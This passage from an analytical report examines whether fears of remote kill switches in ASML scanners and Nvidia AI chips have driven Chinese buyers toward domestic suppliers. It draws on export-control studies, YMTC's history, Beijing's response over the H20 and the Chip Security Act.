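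Localization rates can also mislead because they depend on how much fabs spend on foreign tools. Suppose fabs spend $50 billion on tools in one year, including $12.5 billion, or 25%, on Chinese ones. If they cut foreign purchases by $7.5 billion the next year because they have stockpiled enough, the localization rate rises to 29% even though Chinese firms have sold nothing extra. Stockpiling in 2023 and 2024 probably held the rate down in those years and may have inflated its rise afterwards.

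The purchase rules also make it harder to tell how much of the shift the American controls caused. If the 50% requirement dates from late 2025, it came too late to explain the 10-point rise the association reported for that year, unless officials had been pressing fabs informally for some time. It could explain much of any rise in 2026. But the requirement may itself be a reaction to the controls. If so, its effect is part of theirs, and an estimate that excluded it would understate what the controls had done.

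If Bloomberg's story of 21 May 2024 had mattered, money and orders should have moved toward domestic scanners in the following months. The Big Fund's third phase was not a response to the story, because the government registered it only three days later, on 24 May, and raising its 344 billion yuan would have taken longer than that.

Aishengna is better evidence. Its two state-owned shareholders set it up with 7 billion yuan in August 2023, nine months before the story, and 박 quotes a Korean specialist on the Chinese economy who says that China's work on DUV scanners had been public knowledge since 2023. China's most important attempt to replace the tools that a kill switch might threaten was therefore under way before the public had heard of such a switch. Chinese officials might have suspected ASML's capability earlier. The story might also have brought Aishengna more money or more willing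 customers later, but no published figures on its budget or orders are detailed enough to show whether it did.

Future data may be just as hard to interpret. As long as officials require fabs to buy half their new equipment from Chinese suppliers, it will be hard to tell from a fab's order for a Chinese tool whether its managers fear a sales ban, a loss of service or a remote shutdown.

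## How firms respond when supply is cut or threatened

National figures don't clearly show why a fab bought a Chinese tool, but a single company's history sometimes does. Some Chinese companies prepared for a cut-off that no government had yet imposed on them, much as a fab might prepare for a kill switch that its supplier has never used. Others lost their supply, and economists have compared them with similar companies that kept theirs.

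### Threats that nobody had carried out

When Washington barred sales of American-designed chips to ZTE in April 2018, other companies saw that the same thing could happen to them. Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said the next month that even with advanced mobile payments, China could not compete without its own devices, microchips and operating systems. Gregory Allen of CSIS reports that Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, described the ban in their speeches as a turning point. The central government then told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry.

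According to Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war*, published in 2021, the memory chipmaker YMTC had spent two years reviewing its entire supply chain to find Chinese suppliers, or at least non-American ones. More than 800 people worked on the review full time, including staff from YMTC's local suppliers. No significant American export controls applied to YMTC when the review began in 2019.

YMTC wanted to know where every part of its production line came from, down to the machines' screws and bearings, how long each took to arrive and what could replace it. It scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, rating American parts the most dangerous, and sent engineers to Chinese toolmakers' plants to check that the toolmakers had reported their parts truthfully. After Wuhan's lockdown ended in April 2020, hundreds of engineers, many from little-known Chinese toolmakers, worked in three shifts inside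 YMTC's fab to replace as many foreign tools as they could. Managers raised the target for domestic tools almost every month.

Nikkei Asia relied on unnamed sources, and YMTC denied the report. In *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report*, Pan quotes the company as saying that it did not want to exclude partners from "any specific region". YMTC was trying to stay off an American blacklist, so it had good reason to say this even if the report was true. Allen's account of the campaign draws on the same reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

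Even if the reports are accurate, the campaign did not end YMTC's dependence on foreign tools. The review found that high-end lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers, motors and several kinds of electronic component still had to come from the United States, Japan or Europe. YMTC kept building production lines with American equipment because it wanted to expand and Chinese tools could not yet do everything. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that the company would definitely go on buying from American suppliers if it could. The threat led to what one person familiar with the work called a "Plan B" for a line that Washington could not shut down.

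A threat can therefore lead a fab to test domestic tools while foreign ones are still on sale. This supports the view that a kill switch would speed up replacement, since toolmakers learn from having their tools tested in fabs. But YMTC's managers had watched Washington cut off other Chinese companies, including Huawei, and could easily imagine being next. ASML is not known to have used a kill switch against any customer, so a fab might take that threat less seriously.

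### Stockpiling

Chinese fabs also reacted to the threat by buying more from the suppliers they expected to lose. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, which Allen attributes mainly to this early buying. In August 2024, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by these customers. Nikkei Asia reported in 2021 that YMTC, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers had opened a jointly owned warehouse for parts they might lose access to.

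Stockpiling foreign tools may have reduced Chinese toolmakers' sales, as Allen suspects, but probably not by much at first. NAURA's profit rose by more than 73% in 2020. An executive at Kingstone, which makes machines that implant charged atoms in wafers, said that it and many of its peers were fully booked for 2021. Toolmakers already selling everything they can make don't lose sales when their customers also buy abroad. The effect was probably larger in 2023 and 2024, when purchases of foreign tools were much higher and the domestic firms had expanded.

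Joanna Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, told Electronics360 that China had pursued both stockpiling and domestic research over the past five years. Stockpiled foreign machines would not protect against a kill switch, so a government worried mainly about switches would have less reason to buy them and might spend more of its money on domestic ones.

### The 2007 rule and the products it left out

The most careful study of how Chinese firms respond to lost supply examines the China Military Catch-All Rule, which the United States introduced in June 2007. American exporters needed a licence to sell certain products to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they stopped selling to any that might be a risk.

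A 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product categories. After companies objected, officials considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

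Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that importers of the controlled products went from 10 patent applications a year to 18, while importers of the dropped products went from 10 to 14. Chinese firms of all kinds were patenting more in those years, so the rule cannot explain the whole increase of 8. The method assumes that the first group would also have gained 4 without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is the other 4, or 40% of the starting level. This estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Liu and colleagues checked the years before 2007 and found no sign that research or patenting at the two groups was already diverging.

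| Outcome, 2007 to 2013 | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled products imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled products imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Patent applications on other subjects | +41.6% |
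| Inventors named on the firm's applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Related patent applications by the firms' Chinese suppliers | +361% |

Firms could not fully replace lost American products by buying elsewhere, and they seem to have responded both by changing how they worked and by looking for copies of what they had lost. By contrast, their Chinese suppliers that made the controlled kinds of product patented much more in those fields and hardly more in others. The supplier result is more relevant to chipmaking because fabs buy their etchers from toolmakers rather than building them.

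The 361% increase started from a low base, from about 2 related applications a year for every 100 suppliers to about 9. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Firms that won customers with a replacement they had invented would appear in those invoices, but firms that tried and failed might not, so the estimate may partly reflect which suppliers succeeded.

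The results for the importers are more robust, but not all of them held in further tests. When Liu and colleagues compared each firm with a closely matched one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another test on a much smaller sample gave similar estimates with wider margins of error. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased, which makes it unlikely that firms were just filing copies of foreign inventions.

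A harder problem is that officials kept the 59 categories with the greatest military value and dropped the other 18, and the Chinese government may have wanted domestic versions of the same 59 for the same reason. Its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology began in 2006, a year before the rule. Liu and colleagues tested whether tariffs, state ownership or market concentration could explain their results, but they did not test state research grants. If Beijing was giving more money to the 59 categories than to the 18, some of the increase would have happened without the rule.

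Private firms accounted for most of the response. The sample included too few state-owned firms to give a clear result for them, which matters because the state has large stakes in YMTC and several leading toolmakers.

### Firms on the Entity List

Studies of firms on the Entity List give conflicting results. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 listed Chinese firms found in a worldwide patent database with unlisted firms that had similar patenting records. In the main comparison, listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when the applications were adjusted for quality using how often later patents cited them.

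The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After they were listed, these firms worked less with Americans and patented less. Firms without such partners increased their patenting. Firms with the largest stocks of patents also suffered less, perhaps because they had more knowledge of their own.

Other studies have found that patent applications or research increased after firms were put on the U.S. Entity List. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports that listing significantly raised both, especially among firms facing stronger competition and higher costs. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, cite four more studies that found better innovation performance, more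 patents or higher research intensity after listing.

Albertson and colleagues found that, on average, listing reduced the firms' revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The fall in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms seem to have shrunk without going bankrupt. However, the sample includes only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organizations on the list, and firms had to keep publishing accounts for at least three years after listing to be included, so any that collapsed quickly would be missing.

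| Study | Firms | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products under the 2007 rule, and their suppliers | 2000–2013 | More research and patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Listed firms that patented regularly | Firms listed 2013–2019 in the main estimate | Fewer patents, because of firms with earlier American partners |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Companies on mainland stock exchanges | 2017–2022 | More research and patents |
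| Albertson and colleagues | Listed firms that kept publishing accounts | 2012–2024 | Much lower revenue, fewer jobs, no change in solvency |

The findings conflict partly because the researchers studied different firms. If firms with American partners patent less after listing and firms without them patent more, the average depends on the share of each in the sample. A company on a mainland stock exchange can also raise money from Chinese investors to replace what it has lost, which many private firms cannot do as easily.

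The results also depend on the period studied. Most of the firms in the World Bank's main estimate lost access to American technology before the Chinese government's response to the trade war had much time to take effect. A study that runs to 2022 captures more of the subsidies and domestic orders that followed, so its estimate partly reflects how well Beijing compensated the firms.

Researchers also measure innovation in different ways. Research intensity is research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise while research spending falls. If listing cuts a firm's revenue from 100 to 42 and its research spending from 10 to 7, its intensity rises from 10% to about 17% even though it spends 30% less on research. Patent counts have a similar weakness. Cao and colleagues point out that a firm shut out of foreign markets has less reason to file patents abroad, so its foreign applications can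 fall without any change in what its engineers invent.

The restrictions also differed greatly in severity. The 2007 rule reduced the affected firms' sales by 3.4%, while listing cut revenue by more than half among the firms that Albertson and colleagues studied. A firm that loses one input but keeps nearly all its sales can afford to look for a replacement, whereas a firm that loses most of its revenue may need the replacement more but have less money to develop it. This probably explains some of the difference between the results, although no one has tested it on the same set of firms.

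A fab whose tools have a kill switch that is never used would keep its revenue and foreign partners, so it would avoid the losses that seem to have reduced patenting at some listed firms. But it would also keep its foreign tools. The firms in these studies had to find alternatives because they had lost something they needed, and a fab that only fears such a loss can put off the search.

The two main innovation studies agree more closely about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese patenting rose modestly in fields that supplied technology to the sanctioned fields and fell in fields that used the sanctioned fields' technology. The rise fits what happened to suppliers after 2007. Chinese toolmakers are in much the same position as these suppliers when their customers lose foreign equipment, so they may gain even from a restriction that hurts the fabs.

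### When toolmakers stopped servicing

Two Chinese memory chipmakers have suddenly lost the help of their American toolmakers. In October 2018 the US government put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List after the American firm Micron accused it of stealing trade secrets. American toolmakers withdrew the engineers who were installing and adjusting machines at its new plant, and the plant did not start mass production as planned.

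Che and Liu's *‘De-Americanize’* reports that after the American controls of October 2022, three American toolmakers almost immediately stopped shipments and service to YMTC, and the company's plans for a huge new factory fell into disarray. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) relays a Financial Times report that core employees with American citizenship had resigned. Pan's *Tech war* cites a source who said the company might postpone its second fab.

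YMTC nevertheless kept making advanced memory chips. By September 2024 it had moved to tools from AMEC, NAURA and Piotech, and Chinese suppliers were handling more of the major production steps, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam Research for key tools.

The two companies were at different stages when they lost service. Fujian Jinhua was trying to start a plant, which is when a fab needs its toolmakers most. YMTC had working production lines, engineers who knew them and three years of preparation. Its survival suggests that preparing for a cut-off can make it much less damaging. However, both companies lost access to new tools as well as service, so neither case shows the effect of losing service alone.

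YMTC's history is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between a threatened cut-off and an actual one. From 2019 to 2022, while the cut-off was only a threat, the company tested Chinese tools and planned a production line without American equipment, but it kept installing American machines. Within two years of the cut-off, it was using Chinese tools for more of the important work. The cut-off seems to have sped up replacement more than the threat did, though some of the later progress must have come from testing done under the threat, and Chinese tools had also improved in the meantime.

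### South Korea after Japan's export curbs

Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea threatened supply to a country that had strong chipmakers but no long-standing program to replace foreign suppliers. That July, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals that Korean firms used to make chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. In August, it removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners.

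The direct damage was limited. Haggard and Kim explain in *Disrupting Supply Chains* that Japan blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months but did not ban the exports outright, and it resumed approvals for the other two chemicals within about two months. Japan could also have restricted thousands of other products under its general export rules but did not. Korea relied on Japan for more than half its imports of 707 of these products and for all its imports of 82.

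When a Korean research institute surveyed 1,051 manufacturers that September, about 78% expected no effect, but 60% of the chipmakers polled expected disruption at their subcontractors. The government responded to the wider danger by raising its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020, far more than it would have needed to replace three chemicals. This is good evidence that a government may prepare for what a supplier could do as well as for what it has done. However, South Korea had already experienced a partial cut-off, unlike a fab with an unused kill switch.

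Makioka and Zhang estimate that Japan's export curbs cut its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9%, while exports of the other two restricted chemicals did not fall. Korean firms bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan and more photoresist from Belgium. Korean firms and the local subsidiaries of Japanese firms also produced more of the three chemicals in South Korea. The Korean company Soulbrain learned to make extremely pure hydrogen fluoride, and the American firm DuPont decided to build a photoresist plant in the country.

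Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, found that the Korean firms capable of making the restricted materials invested in plant and equipment rather than increasing their research spending, and their sales rose. Government subsidies were associated with higher profits but did not increase research either.

These firms could expand because they already knew roughly how to make the chemicals. A Chinese firm that makes good etchers might likewise respond to a threat by adding a production line, but a firm trying to build an immersion scanner has to do the research first. A kill switch in an etcher might therefore bring a quicker shift to domestic suppliers than one in a scanner, even if fabs feared both equally.

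South Korea could also buy from friendly countries other than Japan, and some of its new supply was still foreign. A fab that learns of a kill switch in its immersion scanner has only one other supplier, Nikon, which is based in Japan, and Japan cooperates with Washington on export controls.

### Users of rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in products such as magnets, motors and electronics. China dominated their supply in 2010, when it cut its export quota by 40% and briefly stopped shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years.

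Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied manufacturers that used rare earths. They scored each industry by how much of each rare earth it needed and how hard that metal was to replace, then compared high- and low-scoring industries before and after the quota cut. Outside China, higher-scoring industries filed more patents for ways to use less rare earth or none. Carmakers including Toyota, Honda and Renault announced work on products that needed less or none.

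The more exposed industries also increased their exports. In an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above the average, annual export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points between 2010 and 2018. Over eight years, that adds about 3% to exports, a modest gain where one would expect a shortage to cause a loss. Alfaro and colleagues explain it with a model in which a sudden rise in the price of an input that is hard to replace makes it profitable to invent ways of using less of it. In the model, the quotas hurt foreign manufacturers badly if technology is held fixed, but the losses almost disappear if firms can redirect their research.

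China still produced more than 91% of the world's refined rare earths in 2024, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025). An American mine at Mountain Pass had reopened by 2017 and was supplying about 15% of the world's rare earth oxide by 2020, but most of its output went to China for processing. When China restricted exports again in April 2025, other countries still depended on it. Manufacturers had found it easier to reduce their need for the metals than to build a new refining industry.

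Chinese fabs have a similar choice with scanners. They already use multi-patterning to make finer chips without EUV, and they could respond to kill switches in their DUV scanners by improving other steps, such as etching or packaging. This would somewhat reduce the harm from a shutdown without producing a domestic scanner. Fabs have less room to adapt than manufacturers that can use less of a metal, though, because they can't make advanced chips without a working scanner.

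The response to the quotas also depended on a price increase that affected every user. A company could calculate how much it would save by using less rare earth. An unused kill switch does not change the price of a scanner or the cost of running it, so a fab would have to spend money to guard against a loss that might never happen. Governments may be more willing than companies to pay for that, as South Korea's was.

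### Patents and working tools

An increase in patents is weak evidence that a country has replaced a foreign machine. An inventor can patent a better mirror mount or a new way of aligning a wafer long before anyone builds a scanner that runs for a month without a fault. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the extra research after 2007 led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. In South Korea, firms replaced some Japanese supply with no measurable increase in research, so data on research spending alone would not have shown the change.

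Production figures would be better evidence, particularly how many wafers fabs process on domestic tools and how many of the resulting chips work, but Chinese fabs rarely publish them. Until they do, YMTC's move toward domestic tools is probably better evidence about chipmaking than a large sample of patents from unrelated industries, even though YMTC is only one company.

No one has measured how kill switches affect domestic replacement. A study like the one of the 2007 rule would need to compare two groups of similar fabs, one that learned its tools had a switch and one that was confident its tools did not. Too little is publicly known about which tools have a switch to identify these groups.

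## Whether buyers react to remote control itself

The clearest case of a government acting on a suspected kill switch involves AI chips rather than chipmaking tools. In July 2025, a Chinese regulator publicly questioned whether the American chipmaker Nvidia was selling China a processor that could be tracked and turned off from abroad. Officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Chinese chipmakers later gained much of the business Nvidia lost. But officials had been urging companies to buy Chinese chips since at least 2024, so the suspicion may have had less effect than it seems.

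### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export rules. It has less computing power than Nvidia's best products, but its memory performs well, which suits it to running AI models that are already trained. The American government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in mid-July.

About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and provide supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement, which cited two American sources and reported no finding of its own. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown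 technologies were "already mature".

The two sources support different claims. The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced in May. It would require high-end chips to have security mechanisms that detect smuggling, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The proposal was good evidence that Washington wanted to know where the chips were, but the CAC relied on the experts alone for the claim that anyone could turn them off.

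Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned on its social media account that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems. The summons was not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory chipmaker Micron failed one in 2023, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

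Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. The following week, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it added that its processors should not have kill switches either, because hackers would find them. It said a chip with a kill switch would be like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

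Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to deny that its chips contained a kill switch, but lying would have been a large risk because it could have lost customers everywhere if the lie were discovered. Chinese buyers still had no easy way to check. Even a truthful denial covered only the chips Nvidia had already designed, and a future American law could require a switch in later ones.

### From notices to lost sales

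Over the next few weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The notices did not ban the chip, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). In some of them, the authorities asked companies whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware and why they had bought the H20 when they could have bought a Chinese chip.

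The pressure then widened. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that the CAC told the biggest technology companies to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review. The state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips at all. In the same month, the government told publicly owned data centers to get at least half their chips from Chinese producers, according to CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*

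In September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another processor, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

Nvidia's Chinese business was already shrinking for other reasons. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, notes that sales to customers billed in China were $2.8 billion in the quarter Nvidia reported just before the September order, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, and included no H20s. Washington's ban from April to July had stopped H20 sales.

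By the first half of 2026 the shift was much larger. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to China, 44% fewer than a year before, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, while Alibaba's chip unit, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together held 19%. Li (2026) puts the Chinese total above half in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, but finds that Nvidia is still ahead in training the most advanced models.

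The 44% fall implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, so its shipments fell by roughly 530,000. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. IDC attributed Nvidia's decline to American export controls as well as Chinese competition, and nobody has measured the effect of the CAC's accusation separately.

Beijing's role is clearer in the case of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Washington began considering licences for it case by case in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers. Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports, and by November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is nearly as many accelerators as Nvidia had shipped to China in the first half of the year. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.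 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

### Security fear or industrial policy

Some of the fear was probably real. The strongest guidance covered government and security work, where a shutdown or a leak would do the most damage, and China had earlier placed similar limits on Tesla cars and Apple phones at sensitive sites. American officials were also looking into location tracking. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring it for advanced chips.

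But most of the evidence suggests that Beijing had already chosen the policy. Bloomberg reported in September 2024, ten months before the summons, that officials were urging companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the H20. Officials had also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet. Engadget reported that the order against the RTX Pro 6000D came after regulators concluded that Chinese chips were as good as the models Nvidia could sell in China. AsiaOne attributed the H200 holdup to Beijing's desire to depend less on American technology and did not mention remote shutdown.

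Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, suggested that Beijing was using uncertainty about the rules to create just enough demand for the chips Huawei could make, while letting companies meet the rest of their needs with H20s. This explains why the notices were not a ban. Biden administration officials had estimated that running advanced AI models would cost Chinese companies three to six times as much without the H20. Beijing might have accepted that cost if it expected a shutdown, but it would not have wanted to do such harm to Huawei's customers if its aim was to help Huawei.

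Resentment may also have played a part. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials acted after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", which they reportedly found insulting. Lutnick had told them that the sale was meant to make Chinese developers dependent, though he wasn't talking about a kill switch.

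The treatment of chips already installed would help show whether a government fears remote control or mainly wants to favor domestic suppliers. A switch in an H20 that has been running for a year is as dangerous as one in a new chip, so a government that feared such switches would remove old chips as well as block new ones, while one focused on industrial policy would care mainly about new purchases. Most of the reported measures dealt with new purchases, though Gordon reports that officials also encouraged companies, especially those close to the government, to stop using Nvidia chips. That fits a real but limited fear about sensitive work, alongside a broader policy of favoring domestic suppliers.

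Another test is whether technical reassurance changes officials' decisions. If they mainly fear a shutdown, they should be more willing to allow Nvidia chips in data centers with no outside connection, or after inspectors they trust have examined the hardware. If they mainly want to build up Huawei, neither safeguard should change their decisions. Restricting a foreign product that has no Chinese substitute would also suggest that fear is the main motive, because it would hurt Chinese users without helping any Chinese producer.

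On present evidence, the accusation probably changed the timing and legal form of a policy that already existed. It gave an internet regulator, acting under cybersecurity law, a reason to intervene in what companies bought. This effect is much smaller than one might infer from the fall in Nvidia's sales.

### The Chip Security Act

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill that the CAC had cited. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this version. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism for checking whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The department could choose a signal that reveals the chip's location, but periodic inspections of the buyer's site or statements from companies about where their chips are would also count.

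The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

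By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, along with the MATCH Act, to the annual defense package, but Congress had not yet passed it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for American audits.

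None of this involves disabling a chip remotely. However, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could presumably stop a chip by refusing one. If Congress passed such a bill, American law would require something close to what the CAC accused Nvidia of already having.

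The neoclouds may soon provide a clearer test than China of whether buyers react to remote control itself. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips to China, so tracking can discourage few sales there. Most other countries have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to promote, so industrial policy would be a less likely explanation if neoclouds there switched to chips without tracking or their governments started paying for alternatives. If the neoclouds complained but kept buying, remote monitoring by itself would seem a weak reason to replace a supplier.

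### China's silence about the ASML report

Bloomberg's story about ASML's switch appeared 14 months before the H20 summons. No Chinese official statement, company filing or trade-press report since then appears to connect that story with a decision to buy domestic tools. People who explain such decisions give other reasons. In September 2025, on the same day the order against the RTX Pro 6000D became public, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV scanner. Gordon's account of that news mentions tightening export controls on ASML's machines but not a switch.

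Beijing's 50% rule for data centers followed a public accusation about remote control, but no such accusation preceded its 50% rule for fabs' new tools. If Beijing sets much the same quota with and without a suspected switch, the suspicion probably doesn't determine the quota.

The lack of a public trace is only weak evidence that the story didn't affect Chinese purchasing, because a real effect could easily have left none. Someone might start with a 50% estimate that there was an effect. If a real effect had a 30% chance of leaving a public trace by now, and there was a 5% chance of a misleading trace without an effect, finding no trace should lower that estimate to about 42%. If a real effect had an 80% chance of leaving a trace, the estimate should instead fall to about 17%.

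The lower chance of a trace seems more realistic. Even the purchase rule for fabs is unpublished, and chipmakers have reason to hide their efforts to replace foreign tools, as YMTC's denial in 2021 showed. The story also concerned machines in Taiwan of a type that China does not have. A fab in Shanghai could read it as a warning about its own DUV scanners, but the story made no specific allegation about them.

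Officials also had a reason to keep quiet about ASML that did not apply to Nvidia. Accusing Nvidia carried fairly little risk by mid-2025, since Huawei and others could supply part of the market. Publicly accusing ASML would have cast doubt on several hundred scanners that China could not replace, and might have encouraged the Dutch government to restrict them further. The silence is therefore evidence that Beijing did not use the story to justify its policy, but weaker evidence that nobody there was worried by it.

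Even so, the two companies met different reactions. Nvidia flatly denied that its chips could be switched off, but Beijing acted against it. ASML would not comment on its reported switch, and Chinese fabs kept buying the models they were allowed to buy. The availability of a Chinese substitute explains this difference, not the strength of the evidence.

China has acted on security worries about industrial equipment in other cases. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the Xiluodu dam, one of the country's largest hydroelectric plants, had stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns (headline in a Hoover Institution press roundup, 2025). A dam is critical infrastructure, but the chips it needs are fairly undemanding, so its operators could replace them without losing much performance.

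### Satellites, fighters, inverters, cranes and buses

Governments and companies have worried about remote control of several other imported products. Their responses range from removing a SIM card to building a complete replacement.

| Product and buyer | What the buyer feared | What anyone had shown | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, China | The United States would cut or distort the signal in a war | Washington degraded the civilian signal until 2000 | China built BeiDou, which covered the world by 2020 |
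| GPS, India | The United States would withhold data in a war | Indian accounts of a refusal in 1999 | India built NavIC, a regional system, but still relies heavily on GPS |
| F-35 fighters, Europe | Washington would disable the aircraft or end support | Dependence on American software and parts, but no switch | Denmark and Belgium planned to buy more; Spain ruled the F-35 out |
| Chinese solar inverters, Europe | A foreign power could destabilize the grid | Someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in 2024 | Lithuania restricted remote access; many other buyers carried on |
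| Chinese port cranes, United States | Spying or a shutdown of ports | Cellular modems on some cranes, but no known attack | Washington imposed a tariff and offered money for domestic production |
| Chinese buses, Norway | The maker could stop a fleet | A test found this possible in principle | The operator kept its buses and tightened its security rules |

BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, is the standard example of distrust leading to replacement. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and a retired Chinese colonel told the South China Morning Post in 2009 that two of them had gone astray. Officers suspected that the United States had interfered with GPS. The colonel called the episode an "unforgettable humiliation" that had convinced the military to build its own system whatever the cost. The United States has never confirmed any interference.

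However, China had started the BeiDou project in 1994, two years before the missiles went astray, just as it had planned a domestic scanner before the ASML story. The episode may still have brought BeiDou more money and urgency. BeiDou did not offer a complete global service until 2020. China is no longer in danger of losing satellite navigation if it loses GPS, but Chinese phones generally still receive GPS because using both systems gives a better position.

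India had a similar motive but a weaker result. According to Indian accounts, Washington refused to provide GPS data during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan. The government approved a regional system in 2006 and had seven satellites in orbit by 2016, but some of their atomic clocks failed and some replacements never reached the right orbit. By mid-2025, only four of the eleven satellites India had launched were providing positions, the minimum needed for a fix. Despite a lasting grievance and a funded program, India still lacked a dependable substitute for GPS nearly two decades after approving the system.

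The F-35 shows how buyers behave when they already own the product. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also ground their American fighters. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defense committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the aircraft. The Pentagon replied that the F-35 has no kill switch. The denial was only partly reassuring, because the aircraft depends on American software updates, threat data and spare parts, much as a scanner depends on ASML.

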